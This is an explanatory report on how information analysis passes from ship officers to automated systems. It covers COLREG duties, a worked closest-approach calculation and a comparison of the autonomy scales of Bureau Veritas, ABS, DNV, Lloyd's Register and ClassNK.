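# Handing over information analysis from crew to ship systems: autonomy levels, the shared stage and accountability

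## Watchkeeping, autonomous ships and the four stages of handling information

Information analysis on a ship means turning data from the radar, the charts and the view from the bridge into an understanding of the situation and how it will develop. On a conventional ship, the crew does most of this work. Software now does a growing part of it, sometimes with an officer beside the screen and sometimes with an operator watching from ashore. Many arrangements fall between fully human and fully automated analysis, with people and software both contributing.

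### The watch on a conventional bridge

A merchant ship at sea runs day and night, so the deck officers divide the day into watches, traditionally four hours on and eight hours off. The officer in charge of navigation during a watch is called the officer of the watch, and is often fairly junior. The *RO Glossary* from the UK's Maritime and Coastguard Agency (MCA) places second and third officers at the "operational level" of responsibility, and on many ships those two officers stand two of the three watches.

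A lookout, usually a rating, reports lights, ships and sounds to the officer. A helmsman steers by hand on the officer's orders, but for most of an ocean passage an autopilot holds the course. In daylight and good conditions the officer may be alone on the bridge.

The officer reports to the master, the person in command of the ship. The master is away from the bridge for most of the day and leaves standing orders to call in fog, when traffic comes closer than a set distance, or whenever the officer is in any doubt. Under the international watchkeeping rules (the STCW Convention and its code), the officer remains responsible for the watch after the master arrives, until the master explicitly says that he or she has taken over and both of them understand this. The rule guards against two competent people looking at the same radar and each assuming the other is dealing with it.

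The officer has the window, a compass for taking bearings, a radio, and three main electronic aids.

Radar sends out pulses and shows the echoes, which give the distance and bearing of whatever reflected them. Its target tracking function follows an echo over successive sweeps to calculate the other ship's course and speed. It also calculates the closest point of approach (CPA), which is the smallest distance there will be between the two ships if both keep their course and speed, and the time until then (TCPA).

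Ships that carry the automatic identification system (AIS) broadcast their name, position, course and speed by radio, along with details such as their type and destination. The position comes from the transmitting ship's satellite receiver, and its crew type in some of the details, so the message is only as accurate as those sources. Many small craft do not transmit at all, and signals can be forged. In May 2026 the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, added a successor system to its rules as an alternative to AIS. The new system adds authentication to reduce the risk of false signals, according to the IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships operating with little or no human crew* (2026), and the regulations should enter into force at the start of 2028.

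The electronic chart shows the ship's position against depths, hazards and the planned route, and sounds an alarm if the ship strays from the route or heads for shallow water.

These aids do not always agree. An echo with no AIS message might be a yacht or a rain squall, and an AIS message with no echo might come from a ship behind a headland. The officer has to resolve these discrepancies. The international collision regulations (COLREG) require a lookout by sight, hearing and every other suitable means, to fully appraise the situation and the risk of collision. But even on a conventional bridge, radars that compute a CPA have done part of this analysis for decades.

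### Autonomous ships and the people ashore

A maritime autonomous surface ship (MASS) is a ship that can, to some degree, operate without human interaction. This definition closely follows the IMO's *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)* (2026), a voluntary code for cargo ships that took effect on 1 July 2026. The words "to some degree" allow for a MASS that carries a full crew. Under the Code's preamble, a ship with enhanced automation is a MASS only if its autonomous or remotely operated technology augments or replaces functions that the onboard crew would otherwise perform.

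The line between automation and autonomy is not very sharp. An autopilot replaces a helmsman, but ships aren't called autonomous just because they have one. *Framework for Generic Risk Assessment Tool for MASS Concepts* (2020), which the consultancy and classification society DNV GL wrote for the European Maritime Safety Agency (EMSA), avoids the word "autonomy" in favour of "automation". Its reasons are that most of the technology is likely to arrive in increments and that advanced automation is hard to tell apart from autonomy.

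*Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human–Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* (Zhang, Xu and Guedes Soares, 2025) defines a MASS more narrowly, as a vessel that uses artificial intelligence to operate without human supervision. This definition doesn't match the paper's own review of 100 studies, which finds that people monitor and back up the automation even on ships in the most autonomous category, usually from shore.

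Remote operators work from a remote operations centre, a place away from the ship where people monitor or control it. Under the MCA glossary, the centre can be mobile or on board another, crewed vessel. Zhang and colleagues distinguish two ways of working there. In remote control, the operator steers the ship in real time. In remote supervision, the ship runs itself while the operator watches and steps in when needed. Some supervising operators keep evaluating the incoming information and decide whether to take over, while others stay on standby until the system asks for help. The first kind analyses the situation throughout, but an operator on standby may have to start from nothing at a critical moment.

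In May 2026, the IMO described the number of fully crewless or remotely operated ships as limited, though it noted a growing number of successful trials. Kei (2026) writes in *MASS Momentum* that attention has moved from fully unmanned ships to a range of supervised, autonomous and remotely supported operations, all of which still depend on people on board or ashore. Kei is a vice president at ABS, which has an interest in certifying such ships, but the European agency EMSA takes a similar view in its *CMOROC Final Report* (2023), a study of the skills that remote operators need. The report expects the human operator to keep an important role as automation takes over more functions, and to need different competences for it.

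ABS is a classification society, which sets technical rules for ships and certifies that ships meet them. Its surveyors inspect a ship during construction and at intervals afterwards. Insurers rely on the results, and the state whose flag a ship flies (the flag state) often delegates its statutory inspections to such a society. The MASS Code continues this arrangement by letting either the flag state or an organisation it recognises issue the safety certificate. Shipowners wanted to build automated ships well before any international code existed, so the societies wrote their own guidelines. EMSA reviewed several, including those of DNV GL (now DNV), Bureau Veritas, Lloyd's Register and ClassNK. A number of the guidelines it reviewed define their own levels of automation.

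### The IMO's four degrees of autonomy

The best-known way of sorting these ships comes from the IMO itself. In 2017 its Maritime Safety Committee began a regulatory scoping exercise, a review of which existing treaties would hinder or fail to cover autonomous ships. Such a review needed some rough categories, and the committee settled on four degrees in 2018 and published them with the results in 2021:

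- Degree one is a ship with automated processes and decision support. Seafarers are on board to operate and control it, though some operations may run unsupervised at times.
- Degree two is a remotely controlled ship with seafarers on board, who can take over.
- Degree three is a remotely controlled ship without seafarers on board.
- Degree four is a fully autonomous ship, whose operating system makes decisions and determines actions by itself.

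A ship may operate at more than one of these degrees during a voyage, and the committee did not intend them as a hierarchy. Zhang and colleagues nevertheless call the classification the main reference in regulatory discussion.

The scheme was reasonable for its purpose. Many maritime rules assume that somebody is on board, so a lawyer reviewing the treaties wants to know whether that is true and where the ship is controlled from. The first three degrees specify both, but not who or what interprets the data. On one degree-one ship, the officer might compare radar, AIS and the view outside, much as an officer would have done twenty years ago. On another, software might merge the radar with camera images, label every nearby vessel and predict its movements, while the officer mostly reads the labels. Both ships belong to degree one because they have seafarers on board and in control, even though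 software does much of the traffic analysis on the second.

The same goes for degree three, where an operator ashore might be looking at raw video or at a diagram the ship's computer has drawn. Even degree four describes a system that decides and acts, so readers have to infer that it also analyses the information. The MASS Code no longer relies on the degrees and instead uses "modes of operation", which describe for each function whether operation is autonomous or remote and whether people are on board.

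### Four stages of handling information

A finer division comes from research on automation in general. In 1978 Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank had proposed a ten-level scale running from fully manual work to full computer control. One number for a whole system hides a good deal, however, since a machine can be very good at gathering data and have no say in what happens next. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, kept the idea of levels but applied it separately to four classes of function:

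1. Information acquisition: sensing and registering data, by instruments or by eye and ear.
2. Information analysis: turning the acquired data into an understanding of the situation and how it will develop.
3. Decision selection: generating, comparing and choosing courses of action.
4. Action implementation: carrying out the chosen action, such as turning the rudder.

Each stage can be anywhere from fully manual to fully automatic, and a single system can automate the four stages to different degrees. A ship might have highly automated acquisition, half-automated analysis, a human decision and an automatic rudder. The stages are based on a deliberately simplified model of how people process information. In practice they overlap, and a person who has started to suspect something goes back and looks again.

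Parasuraman and colleagues meant the model as a design tool for choosing which functions to automate and how far. They proposed judging these choices mainly by their effect on the people involved, and secondarily by criteria such as the reliability of the automation and the consequences of a wrong decision or action. They put the effect on people first because automation changes the work that remains for them and can add the task of coordinating with the machine.

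The model has transferred well to shipping. EMSA uses the four stages to break a ship's functions into small "control actions", and records which agent performs each one and whether another agent supports or supervises. In one example, a ship is manoeuvring in a harbour. The automated navigation system detects other vessels without human involvement. It also calculates the arrival time, but with support from a remote operator, who loads data on traffic regulations. A single label for the ship could not show that these two neighbouring steps divide the work differently. The MASS Code defines a control action by the same four stages in almost the same words.

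### A crossing ship, stage by stage

Suppose a container ship is heading north on a clear night, and another ship approaches from its right.

The first stage is acquisition. The radar shows an echo off the starboard (right-hand) bow, an AIS message gives a vessel's name, course and speed, and the lookout reports white lights and a red one. The bridge team now has three pieces of data but has not yet worked out what they mean.

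In the analysis stage, the officer of the watch works out what the echo, the message and the lights mean. They probably belong to the same ship. A red sidelight marks a ship's port (left-hand) side, so the other ship is crossing from right to left. The officer takes its compass bearing, waits a few minutes and takes it again. The bearing has hardly changed while the distance has shrunk, which is the classic sign that two ships are on course to collide.

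The next stage is the decision. Under the collision regulations, a power-driven ship with another on its own starboard side must keep out of the way and should, if possible, avoid crossing ahead. The officer could slow down, or turn to starboard and pass behind. A fishing boat lies further off to the right, but there is room to turn inside it, so the officer chooses an early turn, large enough to be obvious to the other ship's crew. Implementation is simple, because the officer only has to give the helmsman an order or set a new heading on the autopilot. The officer then keeps taking bearings to see whether they begin to change, which starts the sequence again.

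Zhang and colleagues describe applying the collision regulations in three steps instead of four: assess the situation, decide which rule applies, and take action. The two accounts largely fit together. However, recognising a crossing situation is analysis, yet it nearly determines which rule applies, and the rule narrows the choice of manoeuvre. Understanding and deciding are therefore harder to separate at sea than the numbered list implies.

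Suppose software takes over the analysis and nothing else changes. Two ships are close together to starboard, and the system attaches the AIS message of one to the radar echo of the other, so the display wrongly shows the crossing ship passing well clear. An officer who relies on the display decides to hold course, and the autopilot holds it perfectly. The decision and the action are both sound given what the display shows, but the officer's ship and the crossing ship are still going to collide. An officer who took a bearing from the window would catch the mistake, but only by doing by hand the analysis that the system was supposed to take over.

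Part of the case for automating is that officers make such mistakes too. Zhang and colleagues cite estimates that human error accounts for 89% to 96% of collisions. Such estimates include only the collisions that happened, not those that watchkeepers prevented, so they do not show that software would do better. They do explain why shipowners and regulators want help with interpreting information.

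How much of the analysis does each step in a ship's automation move from people to software? In what sense do an officer and a system share the analysis if the officer may only be reading the system's conclusion? Who is accountable when their shared understanding of the situation is wrong?

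## What information analysis on a ship consists of

How much of the analysis has moved to software depends on what counts as analysis. The framework that DNV GL wrote for EMSA defines it as making sense of information that bears on what has to be done to reach a function's goal. A function is a job the ship has to get done, such as avoiding collisions or staying on its route. The framework lists four kinds of analysis, and any given analysis can include one or more of them:

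- Threshold analysis compares information with a value that somebody set beforehand. The echo sounder measures 9 metres of water under the keel, for example, and the alarm limit is 10.
- Trending examines past data for a development. An officer takes another ship's compass bearing every three minutes and finds that it is holding steady.
- Prediction combines past data with an expected development. The radar projects where the other ship will be in twenty minutes if it keeps its course and speed.
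- Integration turns several variables into a single value. Software might combine another ship's distance, speed and course into one collision-risk score.

A single alarm can involve all four. To warn of a close approach, a radar follows an echo over time, projects its movement forward, reduces the result to one distance and compares that distance with a limit.

DNV GL's own 2018 guideline for autonomous ships describes analysis as interpreting information "into a situational understanding relevant for control of the function". This describes a result, whereas EMSA's definition describes operations. By EMSA's definition, a ship with a depth alarm has already automated part of its analysis, because the alarm performs a threshold analysis. But the alarm doesn't supply much situational understanding, because the officer still has to relate the shrinking depth to the chart, the tide and the ship's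 position.

A ship usually has several goals at once, and they can conflict. A turn to starboard might take it clear of a tanker but towards a shoal. Under EMSA's definitions, the analysis should describe the situation for each goal, and weighing them against each other is part of decision selection.

The framework also sorts verbs by stage, using a list that NASA compiled for aviation in 1991, so that different users describe tasks consistently. "Detect" and "scan" go under acquisition, "classify", "compare", "identify" and "alert" under analysis, and "generate" and "select" under decision-making. The framework recommends against using "analyse" and "assess" at all, presumably because they are too vague. Oddly, "hear" is listed under action implementation, although a lookout who hears a foghorn is surely acquiring information.

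### Situation awareness and its three levels

Much of the maritime literature discusses situation awareness instead of information analysis. Mica Endsley, a human factors researcher, introduced the idea in 1988 to describe a pilot's internal model of the surrounding world. Her later definition has three levels: perceiving the elements of a situation, comprehending what they mean, and projecting what will happen to them in the near future. IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on its 111th session* (2026), which contains the full text of the MASS Code, defines "situational awareness" in much the same way.

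Van den Broek's (2019) report for the Dutch research organisation TNO, in *JIP Autonomous Shipping*, applies the levels to a ship's bridge. The lookout, radar and AIS supply the elements of a picture at the first level. If the picture is as expected and contains no threats, the bridge team need not go further. The second level starts when somebody suspects that another vessel might be a threat. The team then looks more closely, perhaps by taking bearings or asking the other crew by radio what they intend to do. At the third level, the team has projected an outcome, such as a collision or a late arrival because of bad weather, and has to decide how to prevent or deal with it.

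Perception corresponds roughly to information acquisition, and comprehension and projection correspond roughly to information analysis. The match isn't exact because awareness is a state of knowledge, while analysis is a process. Endsley called the process of reaching awareness situation assessment. The distinction matters once software does the analysis, because a system can correctly calculate that two ships will collide while the officer, who hasn't looked at the display, doesn't know.

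Whether anyone is "aware" in that case depends on whose definition one uses. Van den Broek describes a debate in which critics of Endsley object that awareness isn't only in a person's head. Stanton and colleagues treat the bridge as a joint system with knowledge spread over people and instruments, so on their view the unread warning is already part of the ship's awareness. That may be a good way to study how a bridge works, but it makes it easy to overlook that nobody who could act on the warning has seen it.

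### Analysis as a duty in the collision regulations

The 1972 collision regulations require analysis without using the word. The UK text is in the Maritime and Coastguard Agency's *The Merchant Shipping (Distress Signals and Prevention of Collisions) Regulations 1996*. Under Rule 5, the look-out rule, the purpose of looking and listening is to make "a full appraisal of the situation and of the risk of collision". A ship therefore does not satisfy the rule if its lookout reports every light but the officer never works out what the lights mean.

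Rule 5 has the same wording in the current edition, *COLREG* (2026). It places the duty on "every vessel" and doesn't mention a person. The UK regulator's guidance on restricted visibility, *MGN 369 (M+F) Amendment 1 Navigation Safety*, applies the duty to those involved in bridge watchkeeping, which is a natural reading for a ship with a bridge watch.

Rule 7 covers how to judge the risk of collision, and parts of it closely resemble EMSA's kinds of analysis. A ship with working radar must plot the objects it detects or observe them in an equally systematic way, which is a form of trending. If the compass bearing of an approaching vessel doesn't appreciably change, the crew must conclude that there is a risk. Under the rule, there can still be a risk when the bearing changes if the other vessel is very large, is a tow or is at close range. For example, the bearing of a large ship's bridge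 can change steadily while its stern is still on course to hit the crew's ship.

The rule also forbids assumptions based on "scanty information, especially scanty radar information". Two radar sweeps are scanty information, but a computer can calculate a closest approach from very few observations and display it to two decimal places. An officer can't tell from the figure alone how much data it is based on.

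Finally, Rule 7 requires the crew to assume that a risk of collision exists if there is any doubt. Similarly, an officer who is unsure whether the ship is overtaking another must assume that it is and act accordingly (Rule 13), and the same applies to meeting another ship head-on (Rule 14). Software that always outputs the most probable classification wouldn't meet this standard. It would also need to estimate its uncertainty and have a threshold above which that uncertainty changes the output.

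### Calculating a closest approach

Suppose a ship is steering north at 12 knots (nautical miles per hour). Another ship, 6 nautical miles to the north-east (bearing 045°), is steering west at 10 knots. Both have engines, so the first ship has to give way if there is a risk of collision.

Let r be the other ship's position relative to the first ship and v its velocity relative to the first ship. After a time t, the relative position is r + vt if neither ship changes course or speed. The square of the distance between them is then |r|² + 2t(r·v) + t²|v|². Setting its rate of change to zero gives the time at which the distance is smallest, and putting that time back into the position gives the distance:

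TCPA = −(r·v)/|v|²

CPA = |r + v·TCPA|

With east first and north second, r is (4.24, 4.24) miles. The other ship's velocity is (−10, 0) and the first ship's is (0, 12), so v is (−10, −12) knots. The product r·v is about −93.3 and |v|² is 244. TCPA is therefore about 0.38 hours, or 23 minutes, and the CPA is about 0.54 miles.

Now suppose an alarm sounds whenever the CPA is below 0.5 miles. The table shows the results for different speeds of the other ship, with everything else unchanged.

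| Other ship's speed | CPA | TCPA | Alarm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 knots | 0.85 miles | 24 minutes | No |
| 10 knots | 0.54 miles | 23 minutes | No |
| 11 knots | 0.26 miles | 22 minutes | Yes |
| 12 knots | 0 miles | 21 minutes | Yes |

If the ship is making 11 knots but the system estimates 10, the system gives no warning that the ship will pass a quarter of a mile away. The CPA reaches half a mile at about 10.15 knots, so even a much smaller error could switch the alarm on or off. Radar estimates speed from a series of echoes, and its estimate lags for a while when a ship speeds up or slows down.

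An officer taking compass bearings would also find this encounter hard to judge. At 10 knots, the bearing moves from 045° to about 047° in the first six minutes, while the distance shrinks from 6 miles to 4.4. At 11 knots, the bearing moves only to about 046°. Rule 7 gives no figure for an "appreciable" change, but a change of one or two degrees is good reason for doubt, and doubt counts as risk. The officer would therefore have to treat the other ship as a danger, even though the alarm would stay silent at an estimated speed of 10 knots.

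The limit of 0.5 miles might be the officer's own setting, an instruction from the master or a manufacturer's default. Zhang and colleagues point out that terms such as "safe distance" in the regulations have no standard numerical definition. Whoever chooses the number therefore does part of the analysis in advance, possibly without knowing what the traffic or weather will be like. A larger limit would trigger an alarm for the crossing ship, but in a busy strait the alarm could sound so often that the officers stop paying attention to it.

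Researchers have tried to improve on a single fixed distance. Some of the work that Zhang and colleagues review uses fuzzy logic, in which a distance can be partly safe. *Navigational Safety of Marine Surface Vehicles in Restricted Visibility* (2026) describes risk models that include the weather, as well as "ship domains", which are safety zones around a ship whose boundaries are probability distributions based on data. These methods can represent uncertainty much better than a fixed limit. But an alarm either sounds or doesn't, so somebody still has to choose how much risk should set it off.

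Reducing an encounter to one number also loses information. The CPA is only a distance, so it doesn't show which side the other ship will pass on. In this example the other ship passes behind, which an officer would want to know when deciding whether to turn or slow down.

### Cases on the boundary

A camera system draws a box around a floating object and labels it "buoy". By EMSA's list of verbs, detecting the object is acquisition, while classifying or identifying it is analysis. Van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues (2023), in *Operationalising Automation Transparency for Maritime Collision Avoidance*, had to make the same distinction when they sorted the contents of a display for people supervising a collision avoidance system by the four stages. They put labels in two of the stages. Vessel type and conflict type ("HO" for head-on) appear with the analysis for ships that the system treats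 as relevant to the encounter. Initial labels of the same kind for every ship in view appear only when the designers add the acquisition layer.

Labelling is better treated as analysis, because the label affects what the officer should expect. A boat can get out of the way, but a buoy can't, and it may mark the edge of safe water, which gives the officer a reason to stay on one side of it. *Foundation models on the bridge* (Christensen, Tufte and colleagues, 2025) gives a more dangerous example: a diver-down flag means that there are people in the water. If a detector reports a float carrying this flag only as "buoy", the officer isn't warned about them. Common detectors recognise a narrow set of categories, and the paper notes that many rare hazards, including fires and these flags, fall outside what they were trained on.

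Christensen and colleagues tested vision-language models, which process both images and text, on 40 harbour scenes. The models had to choose a cautious manoeuvre from a set of tracks that stayed in open water, or hold position. Their choices matched people's judgements better than choices made by simple rules based only on geometry. The test was small and the proof-of-concept system used only a camera, but the results suggest that recognising what an object means can change which manoeuvre is right.

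Working out which ship must give way is analysis, even though the answer is a duty to act. Once the officer or the software has recognised the crossing situation, the duty follows from Rule 15 without any comparison of options. By EMSA's definitions, that recognition is analysis, and choosing between a turn and a reduction in speed is the decision. Van de Merwe and colleagues place the label "GW", for give-way, in their decision layer, but on their display it means that the system *intends* to give way, which goes beyond recognising that it should.

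Classifying an encounter can also require information about the ships' earlier positions. Under Rule 13, a ship is overtaking if it comes up on another from more than 22.5 degrees behind the other's beam (the line straight out from its side). A later change in bearing doesn't turn the overtaking ship into a crossing ship, and the overtaking ship must keep clear until it is finally past. Software that used only the current positions could therefore assign the duty to keep clear to the wrong ship.

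The IMO's MASS Code similarly separates understanding from acting. Its navigation chapter treats situational awareness and collision avoidance as separate sub-functions, and a ship may automate either one without the other. However, the Code puts the assessment of collision risk under collision avoidance, as the basis for any manoeuvre, while its definition of situational awareness includes projecting the future. If a ship automates only situational awareness, these headings don't make it clear whether the system or the person should judge the risk.

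Analysis also includes determining the other ship's intention, which is a form of prediction. Van den Broek's breakdown of navigation tasks makes this part of identifying a threat, alongside calculating CPA and TCPA. The navigator can communicate with the other ship, check its behaviour or draw on knowledge. The CPA formula leaves out this kind of prediction because it assumes that neither ship will turn. An officer who knows the local ferry route may expect the ship crossing from the north-east to turn at the next buoy, in which case the calculated CPA of 0.54 miles is a poor guide to how close the ships will pass.

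Van den Broek considers intentions very difficult to read. Other crews aren't always rational and don't always follow the rules, and each crew may be reacting to what the others have just done. Sometimes a crew has to act before finishing its analysis, because acting is the only way to find out more. Rule 9 lets a ship in a narrow channel use a sound signal if its crew doubts the intention of a vessel crossing ahead. Rule 8 requires a ship to slow down or stop if necessary to gain time to assess the situation.

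### The dispute over separating perception from assessment

Van den Broek argues more generally that navigation can't be divided into separate sub-functions such as perception and assessment, whether the navigator is artificial or a human bridge team. In his account, awareness builds up from perception through comprehension to anticipation, but not linearly. People's expectations guide their search for information, and they interpret what they find using experience and context.

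This has some merit. An officer who suspects that a faint echo is a fishing boat goes to the window to look for its lights, and might not otherwise have looked in that direction. The interpretation prompted the looking, so it would be artificial to say that the looking came first.

However, the objection applies to only part of the four-stage model. Van den Broek himself lists situation assessment, decision-making and action as separate abilities that an autonomous ship needs. He also cites Endsley's point that a person with perfect awareness can still make a wrong decision. The guidelines of the classification society ClassNK also separate situation awareness, decision and action, but have no separate step for acquisition. The main disagreement is therefore about the boundary between acquiring information and analysing it. Analysis and decision-making also overlap, since van den Broek notes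 that choosing an evasive course requires understanding how the ship turns and whether moving away from one vessel means moving towards another.

The EMSA framework, published a year later, doesn't cite van den Broek but accepts much of his argument. It describes the stages as dependent on one another, sometimes with several rounds between them, and warns against "shoehorning" a function into an unrealistic sequence. It presents harbour manoeuvring, for example, as a set of actions in no fixed order. The framework keeps the stages anyway because they help designers decide which tasks to give to people and which to machines.

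For that purpose, EMSA's position seems right. Designers and inspectors need to know who does what, and they can divide up the work without assuming that the mind works in four separate steps. DNV GL's guideline asks that the combined capability of people and machines in each part of a function, such as detection, be at least as good as on a conventional ship. Checking this requires examining each part separately. The stages can be tested separately even when a system combines them. For example, Christensen and colleagues' vision-language model interprets the scene and picks the manoeuvre together, but they scored its understanding of the scene separately from its choice of manoeuvre.

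However, Van den Broek's objection exposes a gap that a table of tasks can easily leave. Suppose a ship's cameras and radar acquire the information and an operator ashore analyses it. The table may show both tasks as covered, but an operator who becomes suspicious of a faint echo needs a way to look again, such as by zooming in with a camera, changing the radar's range or slowing the ship. If the operator can only read what the ship sends, nobody can follow up the suspicion.

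## How the published autonomy scales move analysis from human to machine

A classification society that certifies an automated ship has to state how much of the work the automation does. Most societies use a scale of levels for this, and these scales are the closest thing shipping has to a published plan for handing over analysis. The societies wrote their scales separately, and the scales differ on when software starts to analyse a situation and whether an officer still takes part in the analysis afterwards.

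### Bureau Veritas: the system starts analysing at A1

The French society Bureau Veritas published its guidelines for autonomous shipping, known as NI641, in October 2019. That edition is still the current one in Bureau Veritas' *Rules for classification, Rule Notes and Guidance Notes*, a list that includes other documents dated as late as July 2026. The guidelines use the same four stages as Parasuraman and colleagues. EMSA sets out the five "degrees of automation" in its review of the societies' guidelines:

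- A0, human operated: the system can acquire information, but it can't analyse it, decide or act on a person's behalf. The crew on board does all of that.
- A1, human directed: the system can also analyse the information and suggest actions. People decide and act.
- A2, human delegated: the system can also decide and initiate actions, but it asks a person to confirm first. The person can reject the decision.
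- A3, human supervised: the system acts without waiting for confirmation. It always informs people of what it decides and does, and they can take control at any time.
- A4, full automation: under defined conditions, the system does everything without supervision and informs people only in an emergency. They can still take control.

Analysis moves from crew to system in a single step, between A0 and A1. From A1 to A4, the wording about analysis stays the same, and only the rules for deciding and acting change. The degree of autonomy is therefore a good guide to who can stop a manoeuvre but a poor one to who has worked out what the traffic is doing.

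The definitions describe what the system "can" do, which leaves open what people do alongside it. An officer on an A1 ship might study the radar and the view outside before reading the system's suggestion, or might just read the suggestion. Bureau Veritas allows a person and a system to carry out a stage together, and it wants the ship's documents to set out how the automation, the crew and any remote operators divide their roles. But the descriptions of the degrees don't show how much sharing there is.

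"Can" is also ambiguous because it can mean either ability or permission. Bureau Veritas' *Different Degrees of Automation* (2024) defines the degree of automation as how much decision-making authority people give the system. A shipowner could install excellent traffic analysis but let it only advise, which makes the ship A1. Another could let mediocre software steer under supervision, which makes the ship A3, a higher degree despite the worse analysis.

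A0 is also harder to find at sea than it sounds. A conventional ship whose radar calculates a closest point of approach sits somewhere between A0 and A1, because the radar does part of the analysis but doesn't suggest what to do about the result. Bureau Veritas could fairly argue that the officer still does the analysis when the radar supplies only one figure. That argument becomes less convincing as the manufacturer adds labels for each vessel, then predicted tracks, then a ranking by danger. These additions gradually move analysis to the machine without the display recommending a manoeuvre, but the scale has only one step to cover them all.

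Bureau Veritas has a second scale for human control, covering direct control from on board (DC0 to DC3) and remote control (RC0 to RC3). Its levels depend partly on whether someone is actively monitoring or only available to answer alarms. This scale is arguably more informative about human analysis than the first, because it separates operators who follow the traffic from those on standby.

The levels have also changed over time. *Autonomous Shipping and Cybersecurity*, by three engineers from the society (Pancorbo Crespo, Guerrero Gómez and González Arias, 2019), presents the five levels of the 2017 edition. According to the paper, the classification depends on who carries out each step in decision-making, including data interpretation, but its table has columns only for whether the ship has a crew and how people control it. The table also describes the system at level 3 as awaiting confirmation,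 which is the mark of A2 in the 2019 edition. Either the definition changed or the table contains a mistake, so "level 3" on its own is not a reliable description of a ship.

### ABS: the system analyses at every level

ABS's *Requirements for Autonomous and Remote Control Functions* (2024) divides a function into monitoring, analysis, decision and action, and defines three levels. At the lowest level, "Smart", the system does the monitoring and analysis, and people decide and act. At the "Semi-Autonomous" level, the system still does all the monitoring and analysis, but people and the system share decision and action. At the "Autonomous" level, the system does all four.

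The scale has no manual level, so the table assigns the whole analysis stage to the system for every function on the scale. This is odd because ABS describes a Smart system as one that augments human functions. Such a system gives passive decision support, for example by detecting an anomaly, diagnosing a fault, forecasting how it will develop or recommending an action. Most people would expect an officer with this kind of assistant to do some of the thinking about the situation.

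The officer still does some of the analysis as part of supervising the system. ABS also assigns each function a supervision level, which depends on where the operator is and how much attention the function needs. OP1, OP2 and OP3 stand for continuous, periodic and as-needed supervision from on board, and RO1 to RO3 are the remote equivalents. In practice, a person who supervises navigation continuously has to analyse the traffic too, because they must understand it well enough to notice when the system's analysis is wrong. Even at the Autonomous level, people supervise the system and can override it, and they can hardly know when to do so without assessing the situation to some extent themselves.

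The label on the certificate is less specific than the table, because ABS gives both semi-autonomous and autonomous functions the notation AUTONOMOUS. It considers the line between them a fine one. For example, AUTONOMOUS (NAV, OP2, RO2) means that a ship's navigation function has periodic supervision both on board and ashore. In the table, OP3 can go with either type of function, so somebody who reads only AUTONOMOUS (NAV, OP3) can't tell whether people make some of the navigational decisions. Using the same notation for both is also hard to reconcile with ABS's own definition of an autonomous function, in which machines perform all four steps without needing human intervention.

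### DNV, Lloyd's Register and ClassNK

DNV's 2018 guideline has five levels, which apply to a single function rather than the whole ship. A function can be manually operated (M), supported by a system that helps people decide (DS), or supported by a system that can also carry out the action once a person has acknowledged it (DSE). At the two highest levels, the function is either self-controlled (SC), in which case a person can override it, or autonomous (A), in which case people normally can't intervene. As EMSA notes, these definitions are mostly about decisions and control, and they were inspired by levels in the car industry.

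DNV's guideline splits a function into detection, analysis, planning and action, and each part can belong to the system, a human or both. Analysis can therefore be shared without being tied to a particular autonomy level. For example, a ship might steer around other vessels by itself while an operator ashore identifies any object that the cameras can't classify. The function would be self-controlled (SC), with "both" entered under analysis.

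DNV has since launched AROS, a family of class notations for autonomous and remotely operated ships. It has been available since 1 January 2025, according to Offshore Energy's *DNV: New autonomous shipping class notation family sees light of day*. The notations cover four functions: navigation, engineering, operations and safety. Each function is classed as remote control, decision support, supervised autonomy or full autonomy. The notations also state whether control is on board, off the ship or a hybrid of the two. According to Maritime Professional, AROS builds on DNV's earlier guideline and its procedures for assessing risk.

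*Digital Twin-based Out-of-Distribution Detection in Autonomous Vessels* (2025) numbers the four AROS-style categories as levels one to four. It describes decision support as recommending actions to operators on board, supervised autonomy as allowing a vessel to take limited actions by itself, and full autonomy as involving operators only in exceptional situations. A system must analyse something before it can recommend an action, so the second category implies machine analysis. The first category, remote control, leaves open who does the analysis, since the ship might send its operator plain video or a finished picture with every vessel labelled. Remote control describes where the operator is, so it fits awkwardly as the lowest level of an automation scale.

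Lloyd's Register published a code for unmanned marine systems in February 2017, with seven levels from AL0 to AL6. The levels combine the operator's location, the kind of help the technology gives, how closely people supervise it and whether they can override it. EMSA's account doesn't list analysis separately. A complex system can contain parts at different levels.

In its 2020 guidelines, the Japanese classification society ClassNK asks designers to break each task into sub-tasks, including situation awareness, decision and action, and to state whether people or automation will do each one. People and systems may also carry out a task jointly. ClassNK (2020) expects unmanned operation to develop gradually on coastal vessels, and partial automation or remote support to develop on ocean-going merchant ships, mainly to help the crew. If that forecast is right, large ships on long voyages will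 stay in a shared stage rather than pass quickly through it to full automation.

### The scales side by side

| Scale | Levels or units | Who does the analysis | Where people and systems can share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bureau Veritas (2019) | A0 to A4 | People at A0; the system can from A1 upwards | A stage can be a combination of both |
| ABS (2024) | Smart, Semi-Autonomous, Autonomous | The system at all three levels | Decision and action, at the middle level |
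| DNV guideline (2018) | M, DS, DSE, SC, A | Human, system or both, whatever the level | Any of the four parts |
| DNV AROS (2025) | Four categories for each function | The category names don't settle it | Control can be partly on board and partly ashore |
| Lloyd's Register (2017) | AL0 to AL6 | No separate entry for analysis | Decision support and supervision |
| ClassNK (2020) | Tasks and sub-tasks | Whoever has the situation awareness sub-task | Any task, by joint effort |

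Scales whose levels assign the stages separately move them to the machine in the same order. On Bureau Veritas' scale, the system already handles acquisition at A0, analysis moves to it at A1, and decision and action follow from A2 onward. On the ABS scale, the first two stages have already moved by the lowest level. This order has a practical basis, since software needs some estimate of where other ships are going before it can recommend a turn, but it can display their tracks without recommending anything.

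The order isn't fixed, though. A master can mark part of the chart as off limits because local fishermen have nets there, and let software choose a route around it. The master has then supplied the crucial piece of analysis, and the machine has made the decision. Similarly, an operator could recognise a diver's flag that the camera system has missed and let the software decide how to respond. The Bureau Veritas and ABS levels can't describe this arrangement, because on both scales a system that decides has also analysed. DNV's division into parts can record it easily.

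An example from the bridge shows how the scales disagree about shared analysis. Suppose software merges radar and camera images, labels the traffic and recommends a turn to starboard. The officer looks out of the window, agrees with the labels and orders the turn. Bureau Veritas' scheme classes this as A1. DNV's guideline classes it as DS, with analysis by both officer and system. ABS would class it as Smart, with analysis by the system alone. If the officer stops looking out of the window and simply follows the recommendations, all three classifications stay the same. Only DNV's entry for analysis should change, and that depends on somebody noticing what the officer is doing and updating the entry.

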